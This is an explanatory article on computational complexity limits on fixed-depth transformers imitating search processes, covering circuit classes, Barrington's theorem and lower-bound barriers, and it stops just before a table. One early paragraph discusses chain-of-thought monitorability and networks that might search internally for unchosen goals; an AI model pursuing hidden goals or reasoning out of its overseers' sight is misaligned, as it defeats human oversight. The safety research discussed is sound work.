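# Computational limits on imitating the outputs and errors of a search process

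## What does it mean to reproduce a search without running it?

A search process is a procedure that reaches an answer through many steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones. A chess engine, for example, tries a move, works out the replies, compares the resulting positions and returns the move that looks best. A program that fits lessons into a school timetable is also a search process, as is a person thinking through a puzzle. Search processes make mistakes, often because they have to stop early, and the mistakes have a pattern. A chess engine with a tenth of a second per move goes wrong more often in some positions than in others, and after enough games one could tabulate how often it picks each move, good or bad.

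One could try to reproduce that table with another machine, such as a neural network of fixed depth, which applies the same series of operations to every problem, however hard. The question is whether the network can return each answer as often as the search does, mistakes included, in far fewer sequential steps. Most of what researchers know about this comes from circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science that sorts problems by the size and depth of the circuits needed to solve them.

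The answer matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Developers first train language models to predict text, much of which people wrote after thinking something through. If predicting the outcome of a search required searching, this training might produce networks that search internally, perhaps for ends that nobody chose. Researchers disagree about that inference. The answer also matters for oversight. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue that current language models have to write out any sufficiently long serial reasoning as text, where people can monitor it, because their networks are too shallow to do it internally.

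### The output distribution of a search

A search process $S$ takes three inputs. The first is the problem instance $x$, such as a chess position. The second is a random seed $r$, a string of random bits that settles every arbitrary choice along the way. The third is the budget $T$, the number of steps the search may take before it must return its best answer so far. The output is $y = S(x, r, T)$. Holding $x$ and $T$ fixed and drawing $r$ at random gives the output distribution:

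$$p_T(y \mid x) = \Pr_r\,[\,S(x, r, T) = y\,]$$

Errors need no separate term, since a wrong answer is one more value of $y$ with its own probability. An imitator is a network or circuit that someone trains or builds to reproduce $p_T$, and $q(y \mid x)$ will stand for the probabilities it gives. (People fit the definition loosely. Nobody can rerun a person on the same puzzle with a fresh seed, so for human thinkers the distribution is partly an idealization.)

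A small game shows how the search's errors arise. The player chooses one of four moves, the opponent picks one of two replies, and the game ends with a score for the player, so there are eight possible endings. The opponent always picks the reply that is worse for the player, so each move is worth the lower of its two scores. In its first four steps, the search checks one randomly chosen reply to each move, and in the next four it checks the remaining replies. When it reaches its step limit, it rates each move by the lowest score it has seen for that move and returns the move with the highest rating, breaking ties at random.

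| Move | Scores after the two replies | True worth | Probability with budget 4 | Probability with budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 or 1 | 1 | 8/16 | 0 |
| b | 6 or 4 | 4 | 3/16 | 1/2 |
| c | 4 or 7 | 4 | 5/16 | 1/2 |
| d | 2 or 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With a budget of 8, the search examines everything, finds b and c tied, and breaks the tie with a coin toss. With a budget of 4, it finds the 9 behind move a half the time and mistakenly returns a. In the other half, it finds the 1 and chooses between b and c, because it never finds more than 3 behind d. Four combinations of values for b and c are then equally likely. If it finds 6 behind b and 4 behind c, it returns b. If it finds 7 behind c, it returns c whatever it finds behind b, which covers two of the four combinations. If it finds 4 behind both, it tosses the coin. In this half of cases, the search therefore returns b three eighths of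 the time and c five eighths of the time.

The hurried search plays the worst move half the time. It also favors c over b, although the two are equally good, because of a 7 that a sensible opponent would never allow. A faithful imitator has to reproduce both tendencies rather than simply play well.

### Measuring the gap

How poor depends on the measure. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of outcomes:

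$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \max_A |p(A) - q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|$$

This distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. Between the budget-4 search and a perfect player, who returns b or c with equal probability, the distance is 1/2. If the two are equally likely to have made a move, an observer who sees only that move can correctly identify its source three times in four. A network that picks among the four moves at random is at distance 5/16 from the same search, so it imitates the search better than the perfect player does.

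Developers usually train language models on a different measure, log loss. The imitator assigns a probability to every possible answer, and when the search returns $y$, the penalty is $-\log q(y \mid x)$, which is small if the imitator gave $y$ a high probability. The average penalty is lowest when $q$ equals $p_T$. In the small game that minimum is about 1.48 bits, and the random picker's average penalty is 2 bits. The perfect player's average penalty is infinite because it gives no probability to move a, a mistake that the search sometimes makes. Moving one thousandth of its probability onto move a lowers the penalty to about 5.5 bits but barely changes the total variation distance.

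Exact imitation requires $q$ to equal $p_T$ on each instance. Most real networks fail this for a trivial reason. They compute their probabilities with softmax, which never returns zero in exact arithmetic, so they cannot match the zero for move d. It is more sensible to require approximate imitation, either in the worst case, where the distance must be small on every instance, or in the average case, where the distance must be small on average over instances drawn from a stated distribution. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the average version. Its "imitation error" is the expected total variation distance between what an imitator writes and what a language model writes, where the text is the model's whole written reasoning rather than its final answer.

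### Four tasks that look alike

"Predicting the search" can mean several things, and the costs differ.

Computing the answer means taking $x$ and returning the correct result, which is b or c in the small game. Complexity theory usually studies this task, and the correct result doesn't depend on the mistakes of any particular search.

Sampling an answer for a given instance $x$ means returning a random $y$ with the same probabilities as the search. If the search returns $a$ with probability 1/2, $b$ with probability 3/16 and $c$ with probability 5/16, the sampler must do the same. A search that uses no randomness always returns the same answer for $x$, so sampling is the same as computing that answer.

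Sampling the instance and the answer together means producing pairs $(x, y)$ with the right joint frequencies, so the machine may choose the answer first. For example, you can produce a scrambled Rubik's cube with a solution by turning a solved cube at random, then listing the opposite turns in reverse order. Solving a cube that someone else has scrambled takes more work.

Stating the probability means taking $x$ and $y$ and returning the number $p_T(y \mid x)$, for instance 3/16 for move b. One run of a language model does roughly this for every possible next token (tokens are the word fragments that such models read and write). Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that the network's computation is deterministic, and that randomness is introduced only afterwards, when a separate procedure draws a token from the probabilities.

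A machine that can state the probabilities of a short list of answers can also sample from them with one random draw. Running the search many times independently only gives an estimate of each probability. The error shrinks like one over the square root of the number of runs, and the runs can be done in parallel, so they add almost nothing to the time. Finding the exact probability of an answer requires counting the seeds that lead to it. The small game has 16 ways of choosing which replies to look at first, but a search that uses $k$ random bits has $2^k$ seeds. In general, this is as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem whose solutions are easy to check, a class of counting problems called #P. Lance Fortnow notes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that nobody knows whether a polynomial-time method for #P exists. Stating the exact distribution of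 a search can therefore take more computation than running it.

### Circuits, size and depth

A circuit is a network of gates without loops. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT, or, in some circuits, majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of them a signal passes through on the longest route from input to output. With one processor per gate, the depth is also the time the computation takes, so it measures how much of the work has to happen in sequence (the serial depth). Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each input length $n$ and ask how size and depth grow with $n$.

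In the small game, the full search makes seven comparisons, which take seven steps if done one at a time. A circuit can compare the two replies to each of the four moves at the same time, then compare the moves in two pairs, then compare the two winners, so its depth is three.

Depth means little unless size is also limited, because a lookup table of all possible instances can replace any amount of sequential work. If the game has eight endings, each scored from 0 to 9, the table needs 100 million rows, and with sixteen endings it needs 10 quadrillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count only circuits of polynomial size, meaning size that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, when they define the depth of a network. The same restriction is standard in most of the theory.

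The standard classes differ in how much depth they allow.

| Class | What it allows | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, polynomial size; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | An alarm that sounds if any sensor in a building trips |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Deciding which of two candidates won a vote |
| NC1 | Polynomial size, two-input gates, depth proportional to $\log n$ | Finding the ball after a list of shuffles of five cups |
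| NC | The same, with depth up to a fixed power of $\log n$ | Checking whether a rail map connects two stations |
| P | A polynomial number of steps, with no separate limit on depth | Solving linear equations by eliminating one unknown at a time |
| P-complete | The hardest problems in P | Evaluating a spreadsheet of true-or-false formulas that refer to one another |

From here on, a shallow circuit is one whose depth stays constant while its size grows at most polynomially, as in the first two rows. The shallow circuit class TC0 is still strong enough to include integer multiplication, division and sorting, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes.

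The cup game, which mathematicians call the word problem of a group, is the simplest case that seems to be beyond them. Following the ball through a thousand shuffles one at a time takes a thousand steps. A circuit can do it in ten rounds by combining neighboring pairs of shuffles into single shuffles, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Nobody has found a polynomial-size circuit for which the number of rounds stays fixed as the list of shuffles grows.

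A problem that is usually solved step by step may not need many steps. Elimination, which looks sequential, is the textbook way to compute a determinant, a number that shows whether a set of linear equations has a unique solution. Computational Complexity describes another method that uses only additions and multiplications, and a general theorem that compresses circuits of that kind to a depth of about $(\log n)^2$. Most theorists expect no such shortcut for P-complete problems, since if one of them were in NC, every problem in P would be.

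The meaning of "serial" therefore varies in the literature. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) calls a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC, which contains the same problems as NC, while He and colleagues use the phrase for any problem that no shallow circuit solves on every input. The cup game is parallel by the first definition but, if TC0 and NC1 differ, inherently serial by the second.

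That proviso is still a conjecture. Theorists have proved that AC0 cannot compute majority or parity (whether an even or odd number of switches are on). *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) lists the separation of TC0 from NC1 as widely believed but unproved, and Kolaitis and Sengupta add that even TC0 = P remains open. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (2026), from November, still discusses what any separation of TC0 from NC1 would look like. Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, in the same month, but Fortnow judges that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

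Expert belief is decent evidence about whether P and NP differ, though experts have recently been wrong about a related conjecture. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports lowering his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain logic puzzles. He raised it to 96% after the proof that VP ≠ VNP.

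### Why a forward pass has fixed depth

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of network whose designers choose the number of layers before training. The input text is split into tokens, and each token becomes a list of numbers. Each layer computes a new list for every position, using an operation called attention to bring in information from other positions. The last layer's output gives a probability for each possible next token. A forward pass is one run of this process, from input to probabilities.

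Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, one forward pass is a shallow circuit. A prompt of ten tokens and a prompt of ten thousand go through the same layers. The longer prompt gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, so, as He and colleagues put it, longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper. The only way to gain depth is to write a token and read it back in, which starts another pass.

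*On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) stresses that "depth" in this sense refers to how the number of layers grows with the length of the input, not to the number of layers itself. A network with a hundred layers can follow a short list of shuffles. The theory predicts trouble once the list becomes too long for the network, but it doesn't specify that length.

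### Hard on some instances, or on most

A theorem that no shallow circuit solves a problem on every input does not rule out a shallow circuit that fails on only one input in a billion. An imitator's accuracy depends on the inputs it actually receives, and many chess positions in real games have an obvious best move.

To make the distinction precise, He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy any shallow circuit reaches over a given distribution of inputs. On a problem that is hard only in the worst case, the ceiling can approach 1 as the inputs grow. They call a task average-case serial if the ceiling stays below 1 by some fixed margin, and maximally serial if it falls to the accuracy of guessing. Their main example of a maximally serial task is a version of the cup game that allows only the 60 rearrangements of five cups that an even number of swaps can produce.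 With uniformly random shuffles, a guess is right one time in 60, and they cite a 2013 result by Miles and Viola for the claim that no shallow circuit does appreciably better on long lists of shuffles. For circuits with majority gates, the claim depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, because an unconditional proof of the claim would also prove the conjecture.

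## How much serial computation fits in one forward pass?

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one forward pass of a transformer lies in TC0 if the network stores its numbers with logarithmic precision. Logarithmic precision means that each number has at most a fixed multiple of $\log_2 n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens. The assumption is mild. A network needs about $\log_2 n$ bits to number the positions in a text, or to give one position a weight as small as $1/n$. For a text of 256,000 tokens, that is about 18 bits, and real models usually store numbers in 8 to 32 bits.

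### From layers to gates

The proof replaces every operation in the network with gates and counts the levels. If the list of numbers at each position has a fixed length, the whole list takes $c\log_2 n$ bits for some constant $c$. It therefore has only $n^c$ possible values, and any operation on it fits in a lookup table with $n^c$ rows. The lookup takes constant depth because one AND gate per row tests whether the input matches that row, and for each output bit an OR gate joins the rows in which that bit is 1.

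Lookup tables of this size cover almost everything a transformer does. Turning a token into a list of numbers uses only that token and its position. The feed-forward step, which follows attention in each layer, transforms each position's list separately. An attention score, which measures how relevant one position is to another, depends on two lists, so its table has $n^{2c}$ rows, which is still polynomial in $n$.

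The exception is the weighted sum at the heart of attention, because it involves every position at once. In the standard form that Kolaitis and Sengupta describe, and leaving out a final matrix multiplication, position $i$ receives

$$y_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of position $j$ for position $i$, and $v_j$ is the list of numbers that position $j$ contributes. A lookup table for the whole sum would need a row for every possible text. Majority gates can do the addition instead.

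For example, a circuit can add the three-bit numbers 5, 3 and 6 by connecting each bit to as many wires as its place value, so the leading bit of 5 feeds four wires and the last bit feeds one. It then uses 21 gates, one for each possible total above zero, where gate $t$ outputs 1 if at least $t$ of the wires carry a 1. (A majority gate with some constant inputs does this.) Here gates 1 to 14 output 1 and the rest output 0. The total is the largest $t$ whose gate outputs 1, and the circuit can find it by checking all neighboring pairs of gates at the same time. A transformer adds $n$ numbers, each at most $n^c$, so the construction needs about $n^{c+1}$ gates. That number is large but polynomial, and the number of levels of gates doesn't increase with $n$. The division that follows takes two short numbers and fits in a lookup table.

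If one layer of the network takes $D$ levels of gates, $L$ layers take $LD$. Neither $D$ nor $L$ depends on the length of the text, so the circuit's depth is constant. The weights don't depend on the length either, so the circuits for different lengths share a pattern, and a simple program can generate them. Such a family of circuits is called uniform.

All of this applies to the network's next-token probabilities, and so to an imitator $q$ that answers in one token. A deterministic search puts all its probability on one answer. If the total variation distance between $q$ and the search's output distribution is less than 1/2 on every instance, $q$ must give that answer more than half of the probability, so a circuit that picks the most likely token would compute the search. If no shallow circuit computes the search, no single pass can imitate it that closely on every instance.

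### Five cups

David Barrington proved in 1989 that the cup game with five cups is NC1-complete, so a shallow circuit for it would give a shallow circuit for every problem in NC1.

Barrington's proof turns an arbitrary circuit of two-input gates into a list of shuffles. Each part of the circuit becomes a shorter list, which leaves the cups where they are if that part outputs 0 and moves all five around a fixed cycle if it outputs 1. The difficult step is combining two such lists at an AND gate. Let $\sigma$ be the shuffle that moves the cup in place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Let $\tau$ move 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Performing $\sigma$, then $\tau$, then undoing $\sigma$, then undoing $\tau$ moves the cups from 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1, which is again a cycle through all five places.

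If the input that controls $\sigma$ is 0, only $\tau$ and its inverse remain, and they cancel. Likewise, if the input that controls $\tau$ is 0, $\sigma$ and its inverse cancel. The cups therefore move only if both inputs of the AND gate are 1. Renaming the places turns the resulting cycle into whichever one the next gate needs. A NOT gate takes one extra shuffle, and AND and NOT together can build any other gate.

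Each level of AND gates multiplies the length of the list by about four. A circuit of depth $d\log_2 n$ therefore becomes a list of about $4^{d\log_2 n} = n^{2d}$ shuffles, which is polynomial in $n$, and each shuffle depends on just one bit of the original input. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can play the cup game on lists of every length. The 120 rearrangements of five cups form the group $S_5$. He and colleagues use a restricted game with 60 rearrangements, which form the group $A_5$, because it is also hard on random lists. This restricted game is NC1-complete too.

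With four or fewer cups, repeating Barrington's trick soon produces only the shuffle that leaves every cup in place, and a shallow circuit with counting gates can solve the game.

### Lower precision and other kinds of attention

A transformer becomes weaker when each number has a fixed number of bits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that such a transformer falls within AC0 if the machine rounds after every addition. A running total rounded this way can't count far. For example, a format with three significant binary digits can represent 8 and 10 but not 9, so under the usual rounding rule adding 1 to 8 gives 8, and the total stays at 8 however many more ones are added.

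The rounding rule affects what the machine can compute. If the machine added exactly and rounded only the final average, a single binary digit would show whether at least half of the inputs were 1, which no AC0 circuit can determine. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) avoids the problem by letting the precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length, so that every partial sum is exact.

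Theorists also study hard attention, in which a position takes information only from the position with the highest score. A circuit can find the highest of $n$ short numbers by comparing all pairs at once, which needs no majority gates, so transformers with this kind of attention stay within AC0. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* that these transformers cannot compute parity or majority, or check whether brackets of several kinds nest properly. A variant that averages over tied positions can count, and can compute some functions outside AC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that only the softmax version in the formula above is in wide use, so we can infer little about deployed models from the tighter limits on hard attention.

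Unlimited precision would have the opposite effect, because a single number could then store an unlimited amount of information. Yuan and colleagues consider such precision unrealistic for current architectures.

### Parallel shortcuts

Tasks that people do step by step can often be done in fewer steps in parallel. Schoolchildren, for example, add long numbers from right to left, and a carry can travel through every column. But a column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right produces one and all the columns in between pass it on. A circuit can test every such possibility with AND gates and join the results with an OR gate, which puts addition in AC0. Yuan and colleagues mistakenly list multi-digit addition among the tasks that fixed depth rules out. When a transformer gets a long addition wrong, the cause must be something other than the class of problems its depth allows.

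An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time and changes state after each. The cup game is an automaton whose states are the arrangements of the cups. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) shows that a transformer can reproduce $T$ steps of any automaton with a number of layers proportional to $\log T$, using the same pairing of neighbors as in the cup game. For many automata a constant number of layers is enough.

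Reachability, the problem of deciding whether a path of arrows leads from one vertex of a graph to another, is closer to search. Many processors working in parallel can solve it faster than exploring the graph arrow by arrow. The first round finds all pairs of vertices connected by a path of at most two arrows. The next round joins those paths end to end to find all pairs within four arrows, and each later round doubles the limit again. For a graph with 1,000 vertices, ten rounds are enough to settle every pair, because a path that never repeats a vertex has at most 999 arrows. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) constructs a transformer that does this by repeating a block of layers about $\log_2 n$ times, with blank tokens for working space. The number of layers grows slowly with the size of the graph. Under standard conjectures, a fixed number of layers is not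 enough.

Ma and Sojoudi apply the same doubling to depth-first search. At each vertex, the search follows an arrow to a vertex it hasn't visited, or returns to the previous vertex if there is none. The transformer writes down each vertex it reaches, so one forward pass only has to choose the next move. Two layers are enough. The first attaches the start of every arrow to the token for its end, and the second uses that information to pick an unvisited vertex that the current one leads to.

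Additional layers improve the choice among branches. With $k \geq 3$ layers, one pass can take into account paths up to $1 + 2^{k-3}$ arrows long.

| Layers ($k$) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead in arrows | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 33 | 65 | 129 |

Ten layers can therefore help the search avoid a wrong turn whose consequences would otherwise appear a hundred moves later. Ma and Sojoudi distinguish this from a guarantee that the whole search will be short. If the target is 200 arrows away, a horizon of 129 doesn't help at the first branching, and the search may still spend a long time in the wrong part of the graph.

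### A hundred layers and a short input

An actual model has a fixed number of layers and a maximum input length, for which Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. In the cup game, if each token holds one shuffle, combining neighboring shuffles in pairs would reduce a list that fills the whole window to a single shuffle in 18 rounds. A model with a hundred layers could use five layers for each round and have ten left over. It may still fail at the game because it didn't learn the pairing method in training or because its numbers are not precise enough, but the TC0 bound doesn't explain that failure.

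Ma and Sojoudi's formula gives an even larger look-ahead, which at a hundred layers would be about $1.6 \times 10^{29}$ arrows, far more than any prompt could describe. Width is a tighter limit. Their two-layer construction gives every token four blocks of numbers with one entry per vertex, so a graph with 10,000 vertices needs more than 40,000 numbers per token. Some growth in width with graph size is unavoidable, because the network has to keep track of which vertices the search has visited, and $N$ vertices allow $2^N$ possible sets.

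Depth becomes a practical limit if a search has no shortcut. If the search takes 1,000 dependent steps and each layer can carry out three of them, a hundred layers cover only 300 steps, and the model has to guess the rest or write down intermediate results. Such cases are plausible for P-complete problems, but nobody has proved that one exists. For any single input length, a big enough lookup table can replace the search, and no theorem establishes how big a table a particular trained network can hold in its weights. The asymptotic results are therefore better evidence about which problems will eventually become too large for a model than about the input length at which that happens.

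### Limits that need no conjecture

Some of the limits are proven outright. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits can't compute parity. The AC0 bounds therefore imply that a transformer with fixed precision and rounding after every addition fails at parity on long enough inputs, as does one with unique hard attention.

Ma and Sojoudi prove another unconditional limit, for single-layer networks, using a communication game. Alice has $M$ bits and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If she may send only one message, it must be about $M$ bits long. Ma and Sojoudi encode Alice's bits in the ends of $M$ arrows, and Bob's choice determines which arrow starts at the vertex the search has reached. If a transformer finds the next vertex, its output reveals Bob's bit. Each attention head delivers only $d$ numbers of $p$ bits each to the final position, so $H$ heads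 deliver at most about $Hdp$ bits, and $Hdp$ must therefore be at least about $M$.

The product $Hdp$ must therefore grow at least in proportion to $M$. A dense graph with $N$ vertices has on the order of $N^2$ arrows, which forces a single layer to be very wide, whereas about $N\log N$ is enough for two layers. The proof counts only the bits that pass between positions and allows unlimited computation at each end, so it doesn't depend on any conjecture about circuits. The result is about width, and Ma and Sojoudi don't claim a difference in the number of parameters or in running time.

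Real models have many layers, and *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extends the communication argument to them. It covers decoders, which are transformers in which each position receives information only from earlier positions, as in all the well-known chat models. Chen and colleagues model a decoder as a conversation in which each speaker hears only earlier speakers. The task is to compute the result of applying $L$ given functions one after another. They proved that any decoder with $L$ layers needs a width that grows at least as fast as some positive power of the input length, while one more layer makes the task exponentially easier.

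This is the strongest unconditional result about ordinary language models, but it reveals little about any particular model because the exponent of $n$ depends on the number of layers and the hard task gets longer as the network grows. The result also doesn't extend to encoders, in which every position can draw on every other. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, proving limits on encoders would imply new limits on constant-depth circuits built from symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. They say this would be a technical breakthrough, because one of the main methods for proving circuit bounds fails on symmetric functions.

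Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess on an $n \times n$ board takes exponential time. A uniform family of polynomial-size circuits, which runs in polynomial time, can simulate any log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers, so no such transformer plays perfectly on boards of every size. The same argument applies to every chess program that stops after polynomially many steps, so it is nearly useless for deciding whether a network can imitate such a program.

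### Limits that depend on a conjecture

The results most relevant to search depend on unproven assumptions. A single pass cannot play the cup game at every length if TC0 differs from NC1, and it cannot solve P-complete problems if TC0 differs from P. The second assumption is safer because NC1 is part of P, so a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would also show that it differs from P, but the reverse doesn't hold. If NC is smaller than P, as is also conjectured, even a transformer whose number of layers grew as a power of $\log n$ couldn't solve a P-complete problem.

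The main evidence for these conjectures is that many people have looked for shallow circuits and found none. The lower bounds proved so far are far weaker than the conjectures. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes threshold circuits, whose gates take a weighted majority of their inputs, as a discrete analogue of neural networks. It places the current frontier for lower bounds at depth two, and even at that depth nobody has proved that an explicit function needs more than polynomially many gates.

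In *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) found a function that needs depth-two threshold circuits of size $n^{2.5-\varepsilon}$, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. The function is in the class $\mathrm{E}^{\mathrm{NP}}$, which contains problems that can take exponential time even with instant answers to NP questions. Theorists would expect such a function to need vastly larger depth-two circuits than this bound shows.

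The bounds for greater depths are weaker still. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) reviews results showing that a threshold circuit of depth $d$ needs at least roughly $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires to compute the parity of $n$ inputs, with $c \approx 2.41$. At depth ten and a million inputs, ignoring constant factors, this is only about 0.2% more wires than inputs.

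A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ may be closer than these figures suggest. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that a bound of the same form would prove it, if the bound applied to certain NC1-complete problems and $c$ were close enough to 1. Bounds of this form are known for those problems, but only with $c = 2.41$, and nobody has lowered the constant enough.

### The natural-proofs barrier

In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich gave an explanation for the lack of progress. To prove that a function has no small circuit of some type, theorists usually look for a property that the function has but every function with such a circuit lacks. In the proofs they examined, the property was also common among random functions, and a computer could test for it reasonably quickly given the function's complete table of values. Razborov and Rudich called such proofs natural.

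A test like that would also break the pseudorandom functions that cryptographers build. These functions have small circuits, but cryptographers hope that no efficient program can distinguish their tables from random ones. The test could, because random tables usually have the property and the table of a function with a small circuit never does. So if a class of circuits contains secure pseudorandom functions, no natural proof can show that a problem lies outside that class.

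TC0 appears to contain such functions. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed one in the 1990s that is secure as long as certain number-theoretic problems, such as factoring large integers, are hard. Grewal and Kumar explain in *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations* that the barrier rules out the two main methods behind the classic results on AC0: setting most inputs to random values until the circuit simplifies, and approximating the circuit with a low-degree polynomial.

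Grewal and Kumar also show how close those methods can get to TC0. They prove exponential lower bounds for constant-depth circuits whose gates can compute any function on inputs with at most $k$ ones but must give a constant output on all others. The bounds hold for $k$ up to roughly $n^{1/2d}$ at depth $d$. These gates can detect whether more than $k$ inputs are 1, but a majority gate has its threshold at $n/2$, well above the allowed range.

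### The proofs of 2026

Several long-standing questions in complexity theory were answered in the autumn of 2026, most of them by AI systems. None of the answers changes what we know about a forward pass.

In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of $n$ variables so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause involves three variables. It states that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. The new algorithm, as Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports, takes time

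$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

for a formula with $m$ clauses. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, but only just. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant ignored, the factor $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is still 0.97 for a million variables and doesn't fall to one half until $n$ reaches $2^{256}$.

The limits on forward passes never relied on the refuted hypothesis, which concerns total running time on an NP-complete problem. They concern depth on problems that are easy to solve sequentially. The refutation does weaken one kind of evidence, because the belief that TC0 and NC1 differ also relies on decades of failed attempts to find something better.

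In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP and VNP differ. These classes concern circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. Anthropic's proof shows that such circuits need size at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ to compute the permanent, which has the same formula as the determinant except that every term has a plus sign. Aaronson observes that both proofs compress the circuits and finish with diagonalization, an old technique that constructs an object that differs from every item on a list. He expects that this is how the proofs get past the natural-proofs barrier.

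That may not help with TC0, because arithmetic circuits could be much weaker than circuits that work on bits. Computational Complexity gives an example of the difference. A randomized program can quickly test whether an arithmetic circuit computes anything other than zero, but the corresponding question for AND-OR circuits is NP-complete even at depth two. The true counterpart of the November theorem would be that polynomial-size circuits of depth about $(\log n)^2$ can't count the solutions to NP problems. That would be a major result about serial depth, but it remains unproved.

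The third advance does concern ordinary Boolean circuits. In October, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gave $3.1n$ as the best established lower bound on the number of two-input gates that an explicit function needs, and a recent preprint reported $3.5n$. Almost all functions need exponentially many gates. In November, Weis used a theorem from OpenAI to prove the first bound that grows faster than linearly in $n$. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) states this bound as $\Omega(n(\log n)^{\eta})$ gates for an unspecified constant $\eta > 0$ and extends it to certain encodings of satisfiability.

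Weis's bound limits size and puts no restriction on depth. The hard problem also lies in AC0, meaning that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve it if their gates accept any number of inputs, so the theorem can't separate TC0 from any larger class. A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would have to show that some problem in NC1 can't be solved by threshold circuits of any constant depth and any polynomial size.

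The latest papers on threshold circuits, from October and November 2026, still treat that question as open. P versus NP was also open on December 3, when *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, 2026) described what a proof that P ≠ NP would require. Among much else, the proof would have to show that no set of weights lets a neural network find large groups of mutual friends in a social network. The TC0 question is a smaller version of the same problem, restricted to constant-depth networks, and theorists can't yet rule out every set of weights even there.

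## Which searches have outcomes that cannot be reached by a shortcut?

A network with a fixed number of layers can't follow a long search step by step. That matters only if the search has no shortcut, meaning a much shallower computation with the same result. Whether a shortcut exists depends on the task, because finding some valid answer can be much easier than finding the answer that one particular procedure returns.

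Suppose a school has to choose which exams to hold on Monday morning, so that no pupil has two at once. A secretary goes down the alphabetical list and adds each exam unless it clashes with one already chosen. If the school only needs a workable Monday, it can use any set of exams that has no clashes and to which no other exam can be added without causing one. There may be thousands of such sets, and an imitator of the secretary has to find the particular one the secretary would produce.

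### A greedy search that evaluates circuits

In graph terms, each exam is a vertex, and an edge joins two exams that clash. A set of vertices is independent if no edges run between them, and maximal if no other vertex can be added while keeping it independent. Finding the largest independent set is a different problem, and it is NP-hard. The secretary's method is a greedy algorithm that takes the vertices in numerical order and adds each one to the set unless one of its neighbors is already there.

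A NOR gate follows the same rule, since it outputs 1 exactly when all its inputs are 0. Each vertex therefore acts as a NOR gate whose inputs are its earlier neighbors. Any circuit of NOR gates can also be turned into a graph, as Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995) show in *Limits to Parallel Computation* with a construction they credit to Richard Anderson. The circuit's inputs are numbered first, then its gates, so that every gate comes after whatever feeds into it. Each input and each gate becomes a vertex, and each wire becomes an edge. An extra vertex, numbered 0, is joined to every input whose value is 0.

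Running the greedy algorithm on this graph evaluates the circuit. Vertex 0 joins because it comes first, and this keeps out the inputs with value 0. The inputs with value 1 have no earlier neighbors, so they join. A gate's earlier neighbors are exactly its inputs, so its vertex joins exactly when the gate outputs 1.

The table follows the algorithm through a circuit that computes "a AND b" with three NOR gates. Input a is 1, and a NOR gate with a single input acts as NOT.

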